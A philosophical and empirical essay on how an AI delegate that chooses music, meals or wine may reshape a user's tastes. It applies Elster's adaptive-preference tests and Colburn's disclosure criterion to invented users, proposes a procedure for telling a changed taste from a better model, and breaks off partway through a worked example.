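# Adaptive preferences formed around an AI delegate's choices

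## How a taste can form around a delegate's choices

An AI delegate predicts what a person would choose and then chooses for them, often without asking. It may pick their music, order their meals, select their news or replace a worn-out coat. Over months, the person's taste may come to match what the delegate supplies. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when the options a person has or meets have shaped it in this way. It is hard to tell from the outside whether this has happened to a particular user, because users look satisfied both when their taste has moved towards the delegate's choices and when the delegate guessed their taste correctly.

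### What people hand over

A recommender system ranks songs or films and shows a list from which the person picks. Its successor, the delegate, also makes the pick. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers at Spotify, gives three conditions that make a decision suitable for a delegate: the person can state the preference in advance, a machine can check the outcome, and a mistake does little harm. Reordering printer paper meets all three. Choosing what to watch tonight meets only the last, so the paper leaves that choice mainly with the human.

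They doubt the first condition because people often construct a preference through exposure to options rather than starting with one. That counts against handing the choice over, but it also means that whoever controls the exposure helps shape the preference. When the stakes are low, an early mistake can also go uncorrected for a long time, since hardly anyone complains about a slightly wrong playlist.

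People want to hand over a good deal to AI. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks in nine domains of work and everyday life. Each respondent rated one randomly drawn task per domain, saying how much of it an AI system should do if it could do all of it. Of the 2,601 answers, 15.0% were "the entire amount", 25.8% "a lot" and 16.0% "none". On a scale from 0 to 4, travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support (1.51) had the lowest. The household domain, which includes finding music, films or TV to one's taste, averaged 2.09, about "a moderate amount". That average also covers tasks such as setting thermostats and checking for gas leaks, and each task drew fewer than 60 answers on average, too few for a reliable figure on the music,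 film and TV task alone.

Respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement also described in their own words how it should work. About 48% of the usable answers asked the system to carry out the task, 66% asked for help or suggestions, and a quarter asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues read this as a wish for bounded autonomy, where the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. But the wish for a final say looks weaker in their own count, since only 8.8% of answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override anything. The tasks were also hypothetical, and the sample was comfortable with AI.

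Respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated, even after the researchers adjusted for trust, expected savings and attitudes to AI. Because respondents were surveyed only once, the results cannot show whether using AI made them want more automation or whether they used AI because they already wanted it.

Convenience seems to be much of the appeal of an AI delegate. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in multi-party negotiation, 107 participants preferred an AI advisor and only 47 preferred a delegate. Those who preferred the delegate valued its ease and having to think less.

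### How a delegate learns a person

A delegate of this kind is a value learner, a system that infers what a person wants from choices, ratings or words and acts on the inference. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes one way to build it. The agent cannot observe the user's preferences directly, so it keeps an explicit estimate of them in memory, acts on the estimate, and then adds or revises entries, for instance when a favourite drink changes. Its error is the number of rounds in which it did not take the best action under the user's true preferences in that round. The framework allows those preferences to change at any time.

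An error count of this sort can fall because the estimate has moved towards the preference or because the preference has moved towards the estimate, and the count alone does not distinguish the two.

An AI agent can also form a working picture of a person from very little information. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 US adults choose between the lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions describing how they like to choose. One AI agent received the 13 choices and another the written instructions, and each predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices got 74% right and the agent with the instructions 71%. An agent given only two of the choices predicted about as well as the one given the instructions. Participants also had to say which agent should act for them, and they picked the more accurate one no more often than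 chance.

The result concerns lotteries rather than music, and the new choices came within the same half-hour, too soon for anyone's taste to change. It still suggests how a delegate could commit itself early. If a couple of observations carry that much weight, misreading one in the first week can affect all the delegate's later choices.

### Preference, choice and satisfaction

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A choice is an action that may or may not reveal that ranking. Reported satisfaction is a person's answer to a question about something they have already received.

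Economists often treat choice as good evidence of preference, and commercial recommenders do the same when they infer taste from clicks and plays. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) revives an old objection by the economist Amartya Sen, that an observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed. Brown then gives six readings of a person who stops at a video for twelve seconds, all of which produce the same record on the platform. The person may, for example, like such videos, have found this one merely eye-catching, think it a waste of time, have hate-watched it, or have looked away because a spouse was talking.

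People's stated preferences can differ from their behaviour. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated news interests of 698 readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But that category had an average weight of only 0.143 in the stated profile, so the profile often included a reader's main interest without showing how much it dominated their clicks.

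Researchers disagree about the value of ratings and questionnaires. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that industry has widely dropped systems that use ratings because they predict behaviour less well. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites several studies in which questionnaire answers tracked users' true preferences better than behaviour did. These findings can both be true if people often do things they would not endorse, since a signal that tracks what they endorse will then predict their behaviour poorly.

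When a delegate chooses for a user, the user's recorded choices, satisfaction and preferences differ even more. The delegate makes most of the choices in the record, and the user's contribution is largely not complaining. Satisfaction reflects only what the user received. A listener can give the music that played the highest rating and still prefer music that never played.

### The pick-and-confirm loop

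Suppose an AI delegate picks music by guessing what the user will like. The user hears its pick while cooking, gets used to it, learns what is good in it, and hears less of other music. Their taste shifts a little towards the pick. Their next skips, plays and ratings reflect this change, so they support the guess better than the first round did, and the delegate picks more of the same.

Media researchers have studied a similar process called reinforcing spirals, in which people select content that fits their interests and the content then changes those interests. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) infer that repeated selection is not necessarily evidence of a fixed preference. It may reflect an existing taste, earlier exposure, or both. A ranking system with an ordinary objective can produce such a spiral even if nobody intends it and the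 user behaves reasonably. Li and colleagues add that these spirals do not always escalate, and they offer the parallel with AI assistants as a hypothesis to test.

A mathematical version comes from Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round a model produces several candidates, and the user picks one, with a higher probability the closer it lies to their current preference. The model retrains on the picks. The user's preference then moves a fixed fraction β of the way towards the average of what the retrained model produces:

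new preference = (1 − β) × old preference + β × average output

A model retrained only on the user's picks stays the same only if the user likes everything it still produces equally. A model that produces only one kind of thing always meets this condition, even if the user would prefer something else, because the user has nothing else to pick. Meanwhile, the user's preference keeps moving toward what the model produces. If β, the share of the remaining gap closed each round, were 0.2, about a quarter of the original gap would remain after six rounds. A model that still produced a little of what the user liked better could recover, because the user would keep picking it, but only if the picks changed the model before the model's output changed the user's preference.

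Wei and colleagues proved their results and checked them on image and text generators, not on people. They also assume in their equation that a person's preferences move towards whatever they are shown, which is doubtful. They cite evidence such as a study in which writing with a biased AI assistant shifted people's opinions on the topic, but tastes in music and food may behave differently, and people get bored.

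### Mira and her music delegate

An invented listener, Mira, illustrates the loop. She listens to folk and electronic music, and values a month of folk at 8 points and a month of electronic at 6. Choosing the music herself takes effort, which she counts as a loss of 1 point a month, so she signs up for a delegate.

In the first week, Mira leaves an electronic playlist running through a dinner with friends. The delegate takes this as evidence of her taste, predicts that she prefers electronic to folk, and plays only electronic from then on. From month 7, her valuations are different. Those of similar listeners without a delegate have also changed by then, but less. Their preferences approximate the baseline, which is how Mira's preferences would have developed without the delegate.

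| Valuations, in points a month | Folk | Electronic | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting: Mira before the delegate | 8 | 6 | Folk |
| Drifted: similar listeners by month 7, without a delegate | 8 | 7 | Folk |
| Adapted: Mira from month 7, after living with the delegate's picks | 5 | 9 | Electronic |

The delegate's prediction was wrong by 2 points at the time, but Mira had little reason to override it. A month of folk she chose herself would have been worth 8 − 1 = 7 points to her, compared with 6 for letting the electronic music play. Many people would not notice a one-point difference, let alone act on it.

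In month 7 the same prediction is right, by 4 points. The delegate did not get there by learning anything new about her. It predicted the same thing throughout, and her ranking turned over to match. Without the delegate the prediction would probably still have been wrong, since similar listeners go on ranking folk first. (A real taste would move gradually, and the jump at month 7 only keeps the arithmetic simple.)

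No one in the story wanted to change Mira's taste. The company asked its system to predict what she would like, Mira wanted to save some effort, and no one was paid to change her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that interaction with a system can alter what people want either by intention or, as in Mira's case, as a byproduct of optimisation.

By month 7, all the evidence supports the delegate's choices. Mira picks electronic when she can choose freely between the genres, and she sincerely says she is satisfied. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, describes this difficulty at the scale of an economy, where a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to induce or narrow.

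This raises the question of whether the delegate is serving Mira. She now gets the music she likes best without effort, but she likes it best because of what the delegate played. A second question is whether a system that learns from her should infer what she wants from her current ranking, her original ranking, or the ranking she would have reached on her own. The delegate's builder has to answer this second question soon, because the system must choose her music again next month.

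## Deciding whether a preference is adaptive

Mira now ranks electronic music first. She may have learned what is good in it, or her wants may have adapted to whatever was playing. Most work on telling such cases apart starts from the account that the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave in his essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982) and his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*.

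### The fox and the grapes

A hungry fox jumps at some grapes, cannot reach them, and walks off saying that they are sour. Elster uses this fable to argue against utilitarian theories, which rate an arrangement by how well it satisfies what people want. On such theories, the fox loses nothing if he is denied grapes he thinks are sour. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor reason to deny them to him.

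On Elster's explanation, the fox wants the grapes, discovers that he cannot have them, and finds it hard to keep wanting them. Something like a drive, rather than a decision, then relieves the tension by lowering his opinion of the grapes, much as people reduce what the psychologist Leon Festinger called cognitive dissonance. This process takes place "behind my back", in Elster's words, so the fox believes he has made a judgement about the grapes.

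Elster expects adaptive preferences to show two signs. People tend to end up wanting less than they could have had, and they tend to devalue what is out of reach. Someone who adjusts on purpose instead tries to see more good in what is within reach. For example, a man in a less than perfect marriage might focus on the faults of the women who turned him down if his preferences are adaptive, or on his wife's merits if he is adjusting on purpose.

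Since the baseline, Mira's number for folk has fallen by 3 points and her number for electronic has risen by 2, shifting the gap between them by 5 points towards electronic. This looks a little like sour grapes, but the evidence is weak. Elster describes only a tendency, and not hearing folk for half a year could have the same effect.

Options can also make people want what they don't have. Someone who longs for London while living in Paris, and for Paris once in London, has what Elster calls a counteradaptive preference. A delegate could cause this too if months of electronic music left a listener craving folk, though that listener would at least complain.

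### Changes that look the same from outside

Several other processes can leave a person wanting what they have. Elster separates them from adaptation because the way a preference formed affects whether anyone should defer to it.

One is character planning, his name for deliberately training oneself to want something different, as Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommended. The person notices that they are frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change. They act on a second-order desire, which is a desire about what to desire. If Mira had signed up for the delegate to get into electronic music, the same rise from 6 to 9 would count as a success. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, a 2022 position paper, opposes a general ban on recommenders changing people's tastes, because users in many situations consent to the change.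 It proposes that the system learn what users would like to prefer. Mira consented to the delegate because she wanted less effort, which does not commit her to wanting a new taste.

People also limit their own options on purpose, which Elster calls precommitment. Some marry partly to make it harder to leave on a whim. Precommitment differs from adaptation because the preference leads to the restriction rather than resulting from it. A listener who told a delegate to play only electronic music would be precommitting. Elster warns that when a preference leads someone to restrict their options, it may later persist only because of the restriction, which could happen to this listener.

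In manipulation, somebody else shapes what a person wants. The political theorist Steven Lukes called getting others to have the desires you want them to have the supreme exercise of power. Elster, drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in the ancient world, doubts that rulers can do this deliberately. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster thinks the subjects are content because they could not bear constant frustration. Mira's contentment likewise benefits the company that sells the delegate, but the company did not plan it. Brown reports an account of manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to serve the manipulator's ends, and nobody in Mira's story does this.

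Elster's doubt may not apply to software. A ruler has to guess what will keep subjects content, but a company can try several versions of a delegate on many users and keep the one whose users complain least. This could select for a change in taste that nobody at the company had thought of.

Rationalisation, finally, changes what a person believes about an option, not what they want. Elster imagines someone who misses a promotion. If they think "my superiors fear my ability", they have adopted a comforting belief, but if they think "the top job is not worth having", their wants have changed. The fox is a borderline case, because in the French version he calls the grapes too green, which is a mistake about the grapes. If Mira says that nobody makes good folk records any more, she may be making the same kind of mistake, which is easy to make when her delegate has stopped playing them. Hearing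 a few good new records would correct it, and if she then went back to folk, that would show her wants had not changed.

### Learning, habit and reversibility

Learning is the hardest process to separate from adaptation. Elster illustrates the difference with a farm labourer. In some economies farm workers earn less than factory workers but stay on the land, and an economist may treat the pay gap as a measure of how much they like country life. On that view, moving a labourer to the city makes him worse off. Sen objected that an initial reluctance to move does not imply a lasting dislike, so how much the wage gap matters depends on how the labourer's tastes would change after he moved.

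Suppose a labourer moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city. Elster thinks he may have learned things about city life that he could not have known before, in which case moving back to the country would not undo his new preference. Or the change may come from what Elster calls habituation and resignation, in which case moving back would restore his old preference. Elster's reversibility criterion uses this difference to identify adaptive preferences, which reverse when the options are reversed.

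Elster does not claim that the criterion is exact. An addict's preference also fails to reverse, though nobody calls addiction learning, and people can lose a learned preference without learning anything more. So a preference that does not reverse still needs further examination.

Still, learning and habituation have very different consequences. Utilitarians can accommodate learning by giving more weight to people who know both ways of life, and a government could even let people try out alternatives without commitment. (Elster has a reservation about taking this far, because somebody raised in the countryside every second year would choose with better information but have less substance as a person.) Habituation does not fit this scheme. If living in a place makes people prefer it, their rankings depend on where they live when asked, so those rankings cannot settle which place is better.

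Switching off the delegate is not enough to reverse Mira's situation. The labourer who goes back to the countryside gets country life whether he likes it or not, but Mira without a delegate chooses her own music. At month 7, a month of electronic that she picks is worth 9 − 1 = 8 points to her, against 5 − 1 = 4 for folk, so she would keep playing electronic and her earlier taste would have no chance to return. The reverse move has to restore the mix of music she used to hear as well as her freedom to choose it.

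If the old mix came back for several months and she ranked folk first again, her preference for electronic was adaptive by Elster's criterion. Her numbers would only have to return to about the baseline, not to where they started. If she still ranked electronic first, she probably learned to like it, and it would matter that she knew folk well before she changed her mind.

### Freedom to do otherwise

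Reversing someone's situation takes time, so Elster also looks for evidence in the situation as it stands. He arrives at this evidence through a dispute about freedom. Some people read the Stoics as saying that a free person is one who can do whatever they want, which would mean a ruler could make subjects freer by removing their desires. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin found that unacceptable and defined freedom mostly by the options open to a person, whether or not the person wants them. Elster prefers to say that a free person can do everything they autonomously want to do, but he cannot say in general which wants are autonomous.

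According to Elster, if a person wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, then necessity did not shape the want, so the preference is not adaptive in that sense. He adds that the person must know about this freedom, because someone who wrongly believes that a door is locked may adapt just as thoroughly as someone behind a locked door.

If a person wants many things they cannot have, that is a weaker sign that their preferences are not adaptive. They have evidently not trimmed their wants to fit their options, so there is some reason to trust their other wants too. Conversely, Elster is suspicious when a person thinks the best thing available to them is also the best thing there is. This is only grounds for suspicion, since a successful Stoic would be in the same position.

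To separate the Stoic from the fox, Elster tentatively proposes a condition. When a person's options change, things they used to rank may become equal in their eyes, and things that used to be equal may come apart, but no pair should swap places. A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to reverse his order of raspberries and strawberries. In a grimmer example, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, and then, once inside, comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. Written out, with P₁ for "strictly preferred under the old options" and P₂ for "strictly preferred under the new ones", autonomy requires that there be no x and y such that

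x P₁ y and y P₂ x

Mira's preferences violate this condition because her ranking of the two genres has reversed. But learning can also reverse a ranking, and Elster accepts this when someone tries a thing they expected to dislike and finds that they like it. The condition is therefore useful only when there is some reason to think that learning is not the explanation.

### Removed options and unmet options

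The freedom test gives the opposite result for Mira. She knew she could play folk whenever she liked with a little effort, so by Elster's argument, necessity did not shape her taste.

That conclusion is correct, but a delegate does not change preferences by making options unavailable. The fox's grapes are a removed option, one that a person can no longer get. Folk became an unmet option for Mira, one that she could have had at once but no longer came across. She was always free to choose it, but her taste changed anyway because of what filled her evenings.

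Elster remarks that people more naturally think of preferences as arising from the life someone leads than from the set of lives open to them, but he judges the difference to be only conceptual. That is nearly true for his labourer, since living in the country largely decides which ways of life are within reach. With a delegate, a person's available options can stay the same for years while the options they encounter shrink to one.

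The freedom test treats options a person knows about differently from options she doesn't. Mira knows that folk exists, but she does not know about the genres the delegate never played and no friend ever mentioned. Those genres fail Elster's requirement of knowledge, so her freedom to play them does not show whether her preference is adaptive. Ruan raises a related worry, that a delegate may follow a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing their capacity to revise it. Ruan would ask whether the person has meaningful options, understands the consequences, can refuse, and can still change their objective.

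If any unmet option is enough to make a preference adaptive, then all tastes are adaptive and the word is useless, because nobody meets everything. Karavolas (2017), in *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, an undergraduate thesis, makes a similar point about options in general: every preference forms under some limit, and even siblings who grow up together have different sets of options. She uses awareness to identify ordinary taste formation. She does not like spicy food, but she counts this as ordinary because she can see that she might have liked it had she grown up eating it. With a delegate, we can also compare what Mira meets with a baseline, which is what she would have met without the delegate, rather than with all the music in the world. The delegate narrows her options only to the extent that she would have met more without it.

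Mira also lacks the fox's frustration, since she never wanted music she could not have and the delegate's early mistake did her little harm. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* reads Elster as describing a non-conscious reaction to the pain of unreachable desires, and treats that as one form of adaptation among several. On this narrow reading of Elster, Mira's preference is not adaptive.

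Elster's example of the labourer supports a wider reading. Elster puts habituation next to resignation when he explains how the labourer might come to prefer the city, and he calls both adaptive, though a man can get used to city life without ever having longed for it painfully. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes Elster's adaptive preferences as changes that happen to a person unintentionally, with no mention of pain. The wider reading seems better for delegates. The fox's opinion was a bad guide because it depended on his situation rather than on the grapes, and a taste formed by habit can have the same fault. On this reading, though, calling a preference adaptive is a weaker criticism, because frustration showed that the fox had lost something he wanted, and habit alone does not show that about Mira.

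### Judging a change by the wants it produced

Elster's main case is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Historians disagree about whether it made people better off between 1750 and 1850, and they mostly compare wages, illness, mortality and employment. Elster adds that industrialization may also have raised what people wanted, perhaps faster than what they could get. Anyone judging whether they became better off then has to decide which wants to use as the measure.

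He compares three societies: the one before industry, the industrial one that followed, and a possible one in which people enjoy more of the benefits of industry. The figures below are invented to fit his assumptions.

| Total satisfaction | Before industry | Industrial | Further industrialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the wants people had before industry | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| By the wants people had after it | 3 | 8 | 12 |

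Before industrialization, people live in the best society they can imagine, and their satisfaction is 10. Their grandchildren, living after industrialization, are less satisfied, at 8, and long for a society they do not yet have. They would still hate to go back, which would lower their satisfaction to 3.

Utilitarians who use only rankings, without adding up satisfaction across people or times, cannot recommend either society, because each set of wants favours a different one. Utilitarians who do add up satisfaction must recommend staying in the pre-industrial society, because satisfaction there is 10 rather than 8. Elster rejects that conclusion, comparing it to solving social problems with tranquillisers. He argues that the autonomy people gain by coming to want things for themselves can outweigh a loss of satisfaction.

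He calls such a change a release from adaptation, recognisable because people now most want something they can't have. This makes complaints about a delegate harder to interpret. If a company widened the range of what its delegate plays and users became less satisfied, the new picks might be worse, or some users might have started to want things again.

Elster admits that the argument has a gap, because people's frustration after industrialisation might come from inflated hopes rather than higher wants, and a utilitarian could fairly discount unhappiness that rests on a false belief. He sees no simple way to tell inflated hopes from higher wants in practice, because a stronger desire for improvement makes people think it more likely, and thinking it likely strengthens the desire. He does conclude that a preference does not always show how it was formed, so judging it requires knowing its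 history.

### Covert influence

Elster's account depends on autonomy, which he never defines. He treats autonomous desires as whatever remains after he removes those that arose in one of several bad ways. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds this circular, because Elster needs to know what autonomy is to explain why those ways are bad.

Colburn also doubts that Elster clearly distinguishes adaptation from character planning, and considers three distinctions Elster might have meant. Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but planning has causes too. He stresses that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the way people come to want food or sleep, and nobody objects to that. He also says that drives shape preferences in adaptation, while second-order desires shape them in planning. This seems more promising, but Colburn responds with an example from the philosopher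 Marilyn Friedman. A wife brought up to want to be obedient may unconsciously suppress her wish not to wash the dishes. A second-order desire has shaped her preference, but she is hardly more autonomous for it, and that desire may itself have adapted to the few options her society gave her.

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. People decide for themselves when they would judge the thing valuable if they reflected on it and their reflection is independent, meaning free of influences that take the decision away from them. One such influence is covert influence, which occurs when the explanation for a preference is hidden from the person and would stop being the explanation if it were not hidden.

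The philosopher Roger Crisp, on whom Colburn draws, gives the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People leave wanting ice cream because of the frames, but they would say they want it because it is nice. Nobody could sincerely give the frames as their own reason. Crisp also imagines advertisements that link a brand of make-up to an unconscious wish for adventure. Buyers think they want the make-up in order to look good, and they would laugh at an advertisement that openly promised adventure from a cosmetic.

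The fox fits the same pattern. He cannot think "I believe these grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on believing they are sour. By contrast, someone who deliberately shapes their own character knows why their wants are changing, and this doesn't stop the change.

Colburn adds that a person who fails to change their own wants might turn to an expert in covert methods. This is still character planning, because the person knows they decided to use the methods, even though the methods themselves stay hidden. The qualification suits delegates unusually well. For example, a reader makes this kind of decision when they ask a delegate to wean them off celebrity gossip without telling them when or how.

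### The disclosure test

Colburn's condition suggests a test that a company could run. The company would tell Mira how the delegate misread one dinner, what it has played since, and that similar listeners still rank folk first, and then see whether she keeps her preference.

Mira might well keep her liking for electronic music if she learned how it formed. People can accept "I heard a lot of it and got to know it" as an explanation of their own taste without losing the taste, and most know that they have acquired tastes this way. The explanation was hidden from Mira, but it did not have to be hidden for her taste to form. So the rise in her liking from 6 to 9 is probably not covert in Colburn's sense.

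Her lower rating for folk is less secure. If she says that folk has become dull to her, when in fact she has not heard any for months, she is closer to the fox. Once she knows this, she cannot honestly say that dullness explains the change. She may not return to 8, but she has a reason to distrust her 5 until she has listened again.

Mira's reasons can also help show whether her preference is adaptive. The philosopher Luc Bovens, whom Colburn cites and sets aside, thinks that people who plan their character typically revise the reasons behind a ranking, while people who adapt only re-rank the items. If Mira still says that she cares most about lyrics and acoustic instruments, yet ranks electronic first, her ranking has changed without her reasons, which on Bovens's view suggests adaptation. Critics have objected that Bovens focuses on the wrong thing and misses some kinds of adaptation, so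 the preference could still be adaptive even if her reasons matched her ranking.

The test has weaknesses. Crisp notes that people can learn of a subliminal advertisement and still want the ice cream. They may find good reasons for wanting it, or they may reject the desire and be left with a craving. Keeping a preference after disclosure therefore shows that it can now rest on other reasons, but not that the influence was never covert. Reasons are also easy to find, and someone who has paid for a delegate for six months may be motivated to find them. Mira also answers in month 7, when her opinion of her own taste may have changed along with the taste, as the obedient wife's did.

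The test also tends to pass a delegate that changes people only by what it plays, however much it changes them, because habit rarely needs secrecy. Whether that is a flaw depends on what autonomy requires, and Colburn concedes that his account will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently. Karavolas is more permissive, and argues that an adapted preference can be autonomous if the person endorses it on reflection.

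### A checklist, and two cases that divide it

These are the questions in a form that someone reviewing a delegate's user could ask.

| Criterion | Question | Answer that points to adaptation | Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Does the old ranking return once she has the facts about the options right? | No | No, unless she wrongly thinks that good folk has dried up |
| Planning | Did she set out to change what she wants? | No | No |
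| Manipulation | Did anyone else set out to change it? | No | No |
| Frustration | Did she want something she could not get? | Yes, on the narrow reading | No |
| Freedom | Could she have had the other option, and did she know it? | No | Yes for folk, no for music she has never heard of |
| Reversibility | Does the old ranking return when the old mix of options does? | Yes | Unknown until she tries |
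| Swapped order | Have two options changed places, rather than becoming equal? | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure | Does the preference depend on her not knowing how it arose? | Yes | Probably not for electronic, possibly for folk |

Reviewers should first ask the questions about belief, planning and manipulation, which rule out other explanations. The later criteria can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same person, as two invented users show.

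Omar's delegate orders his lunches at work and favours the nearest kitchen, which uses little salt. After half a year, food from other places tastes too salty to him. He knew he could have ordered from anywhere, so his preference is not adaptive by the freedom test. When a colleague explains how his taste changed, he is rather pleased and keeps the lunches, so it is not adaptive by the disclosure test either. But a month of his old lunches brings his old taste back, so it is adaptive by the reversibility test.

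For Omar, disclosure is the better guide to whether a reviewer should respect his choice of lunch, because he knows how he came to like the food and endorses the result. Reversibility is better for judging whether the delegate guessed his taste correctly in the first place, since his liking for mild food now is no evidence that he liked it before the delegate started ordering.

Ines's delegate buys her wine, and happens to send one particular label whenever her calendar shows guests. She comes to rank that label first and credits the flavour. When the delegate goes back to its old selection, for guests and ordinary evenings alike, her ranking does not change, so by the reversibility test she has learned something about wine. She was also free to buy any bottle. Then she finds out about the calendar, realises she had been enjoying her friends' company, and no longer ranks the label above the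 others. Her preference depended on her not knowing where it came from, so by the disclosure test it was covert.

Disclosure seems clearly right here. Elster allowed that a preference can persist without anyone having learned anything, as in addiction. In Ines's case, a mistaken association has the same effect. A builder who relied on reversibility alone would record her liking for the wine as learned and keep buying it.

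## Checking whether the taste moved or the model improved

A company that runs a delegate usually judges it by how often its picks match what the user wants. For Mira, that rate has risen since she signed up, either because the model learned what she likes or because she came to like what it picks. The company would probably report either as better personalisation.

### Why the logs cannot settle it

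Jonas, another invented listener, starts like Mira with folk at 8 and electronic at 6, and his delegate makes the same mistake about a dinner with friends. Jonas skips enough songs that the delegate revises its prediction in the second month and plays folk from then on. His taste does not change. After a year, both listeners' logs contain few skips and good ratings. An analyst might notice that only Jonas's delegate switched genre, but a real delegate may retrain constantly and pick from millions of songs, so its picks keep changing whether or not it is learning anything.

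The match depends on the model, M, and the person's taste, T, and both have had a year to change:

rise in match = match(M₁₂, T₁₂) − match(M₁, T₁)

A log pairs each month's model only with that month's taste. Pairing the old model with the new taste would show whether the taste moved or the model improved. Without that combination, both explanations fit the data, and more data of the same kind would not help. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

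Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, faced a version of this problem even with random assignment and a sample of 200,000 users. For about a week in 2022, a Chinese short-video platform raised the ranking of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The change applied to a random tenth of users between 1 and 5 a.m., and ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. Late-night use rose by about 14% that week compared with the control group, and was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week afterwards.

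Luo and colleagues think the clips uncovered a liking for celebrity content that the recommender had been under-supplying, and that the recommender then learned to supply more of it. But the clips could also have worked as advertising and given people a new taste. To tell these apart, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play

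The system controls what it recommends, and its recommendations shifted towards celebrity content and related categories such as games and anime. The share of recommendations that users play also depends on the users, and it rose in almost every category. That rise could come from better picks within each category or from viewers coming to like more of what they saw. The shift in recommendations is good evidence that the system updated, but it doesn't rule out a change in the viewers, because an advertisement's effect on them could spread to the same related categories.

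### Scoring a model on choices it influenced

Developers normally test a predictive model on data held back from training. With a delegate, that data comes from evenings when the delegate was already choosing. In month 2, Mira lets the electronic playlists run and rarely skips, so a model can score close to 100% by predicting electronic. If she had seen both genres side by side that month, she would have picked folk more often.

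*Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, explains that evaluation data from a live system favour the assumptions already in that system and count against changes to it. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, distinguishes loops in which a model retrains or tests itself on the results of its own decisions from loops in which users change their preferences in response to its suggestions. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that a retraining loop can occur even if no user's preferences change. A narrower user profile therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user's taste has narrowed. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) cautions that its own results show a shift in how the system represents users rather than in what they intrinsically like.

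Researchers have tried to correct such records statistically. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2017) tries to recover the ratings people would have given without the feedback. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) models how recommending an item makes a rating of it more likely, and includes a toy example in which a film recommender that learns from its own output wrongly treats two users as sharing a taste. These corrections help less when the taste itself has moved than when the record misrepresents it. A perfect record of month 12 would correctly show that Mira prefers electronic, but the company still wouldn't know whether its model had learned anything.

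A high match can also come from knowing how people in general choose. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, an AI agent with no information about the person predicted 65% of the new choices, only nine percentage points fewer than the agent that had seen 13 of the person's earlier choices.

Mira's own experience has the same gap as the logs, because a year of electronic music taught her very little about whether she still likes folk. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) models people who discover their preferences by consuming things. When someone mostly consumes similar things, each new experience adds little information, and a biased taste can persist.

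### A procedure in four steps

Nobody can look up a person's true preferences to check a model against them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which builds a baseline into a recommender's training objective, makes this point and relies on predicting behaviour instead. A company can do something similar by collecting choices that its delegate did not influence on the day:

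1. Before the delegate starts, record choices that the person makes without seeing its picks.
2. Months later, record new choices in the same way and score the first model on them, unchanged.
3. Record choices on both dates from similar people who have no delegate.
4. Run an offer test, which gives the person a real, easy chance at the options the delegate left out, and see whether the preference holds.

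For the hidden-pick choices, Mira would see a folk playlist and an electronic one side by side, in random order and equally easy to play. She should not know that her choices will score the delegate, because she might try to agree with it. Ellis and Huang took the same precaution with their subjects, who might otherwise have chosen whatever fitted their earlier choices or instructions. They also made the second set of lotteries similar to the first, so that a change in the score would not simply reflect harder questions.

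Scoring the first model on the person's later choices supplies the combination missing from the logs. That model stays fixed, so if its match rises by more than chance on comparable choices, the person's choices have changed. *DeepDrummer* (2020), a system that learns a listener's taste in drum loops, used the reverse arrangement. Each listener rated 80 loops while the model updated after every rating. The listener then rated loops from the first and last models in shuffled order, because about ten minutes of rating might have changed how they rated. This comparison holds the listener's taste roughly constant and shows whether the model improved. A company can run both this comparison and the test with the fixed model.

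The comparison has to include people without a delegate because tastes drift anyway. Mira has a delegate, so nobody can observe how her taste would have changed without one, but similar listeners who don't have one provide an estimate.

A company can use the offer test to apply Elster's reversibility criterion. The company puts the old mix of music back into Mira's evenings for some months, makes it as easy to keep playing as electronic music, and then repeats the hidden-pick choices.

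### Mira's year in numbers

To turn Mira's valuations into choices, the example uses a logit rule, a standard formula for people who usually but not always pick what they value more:

chance of choosing electronic = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2 × (electronic − folk)))

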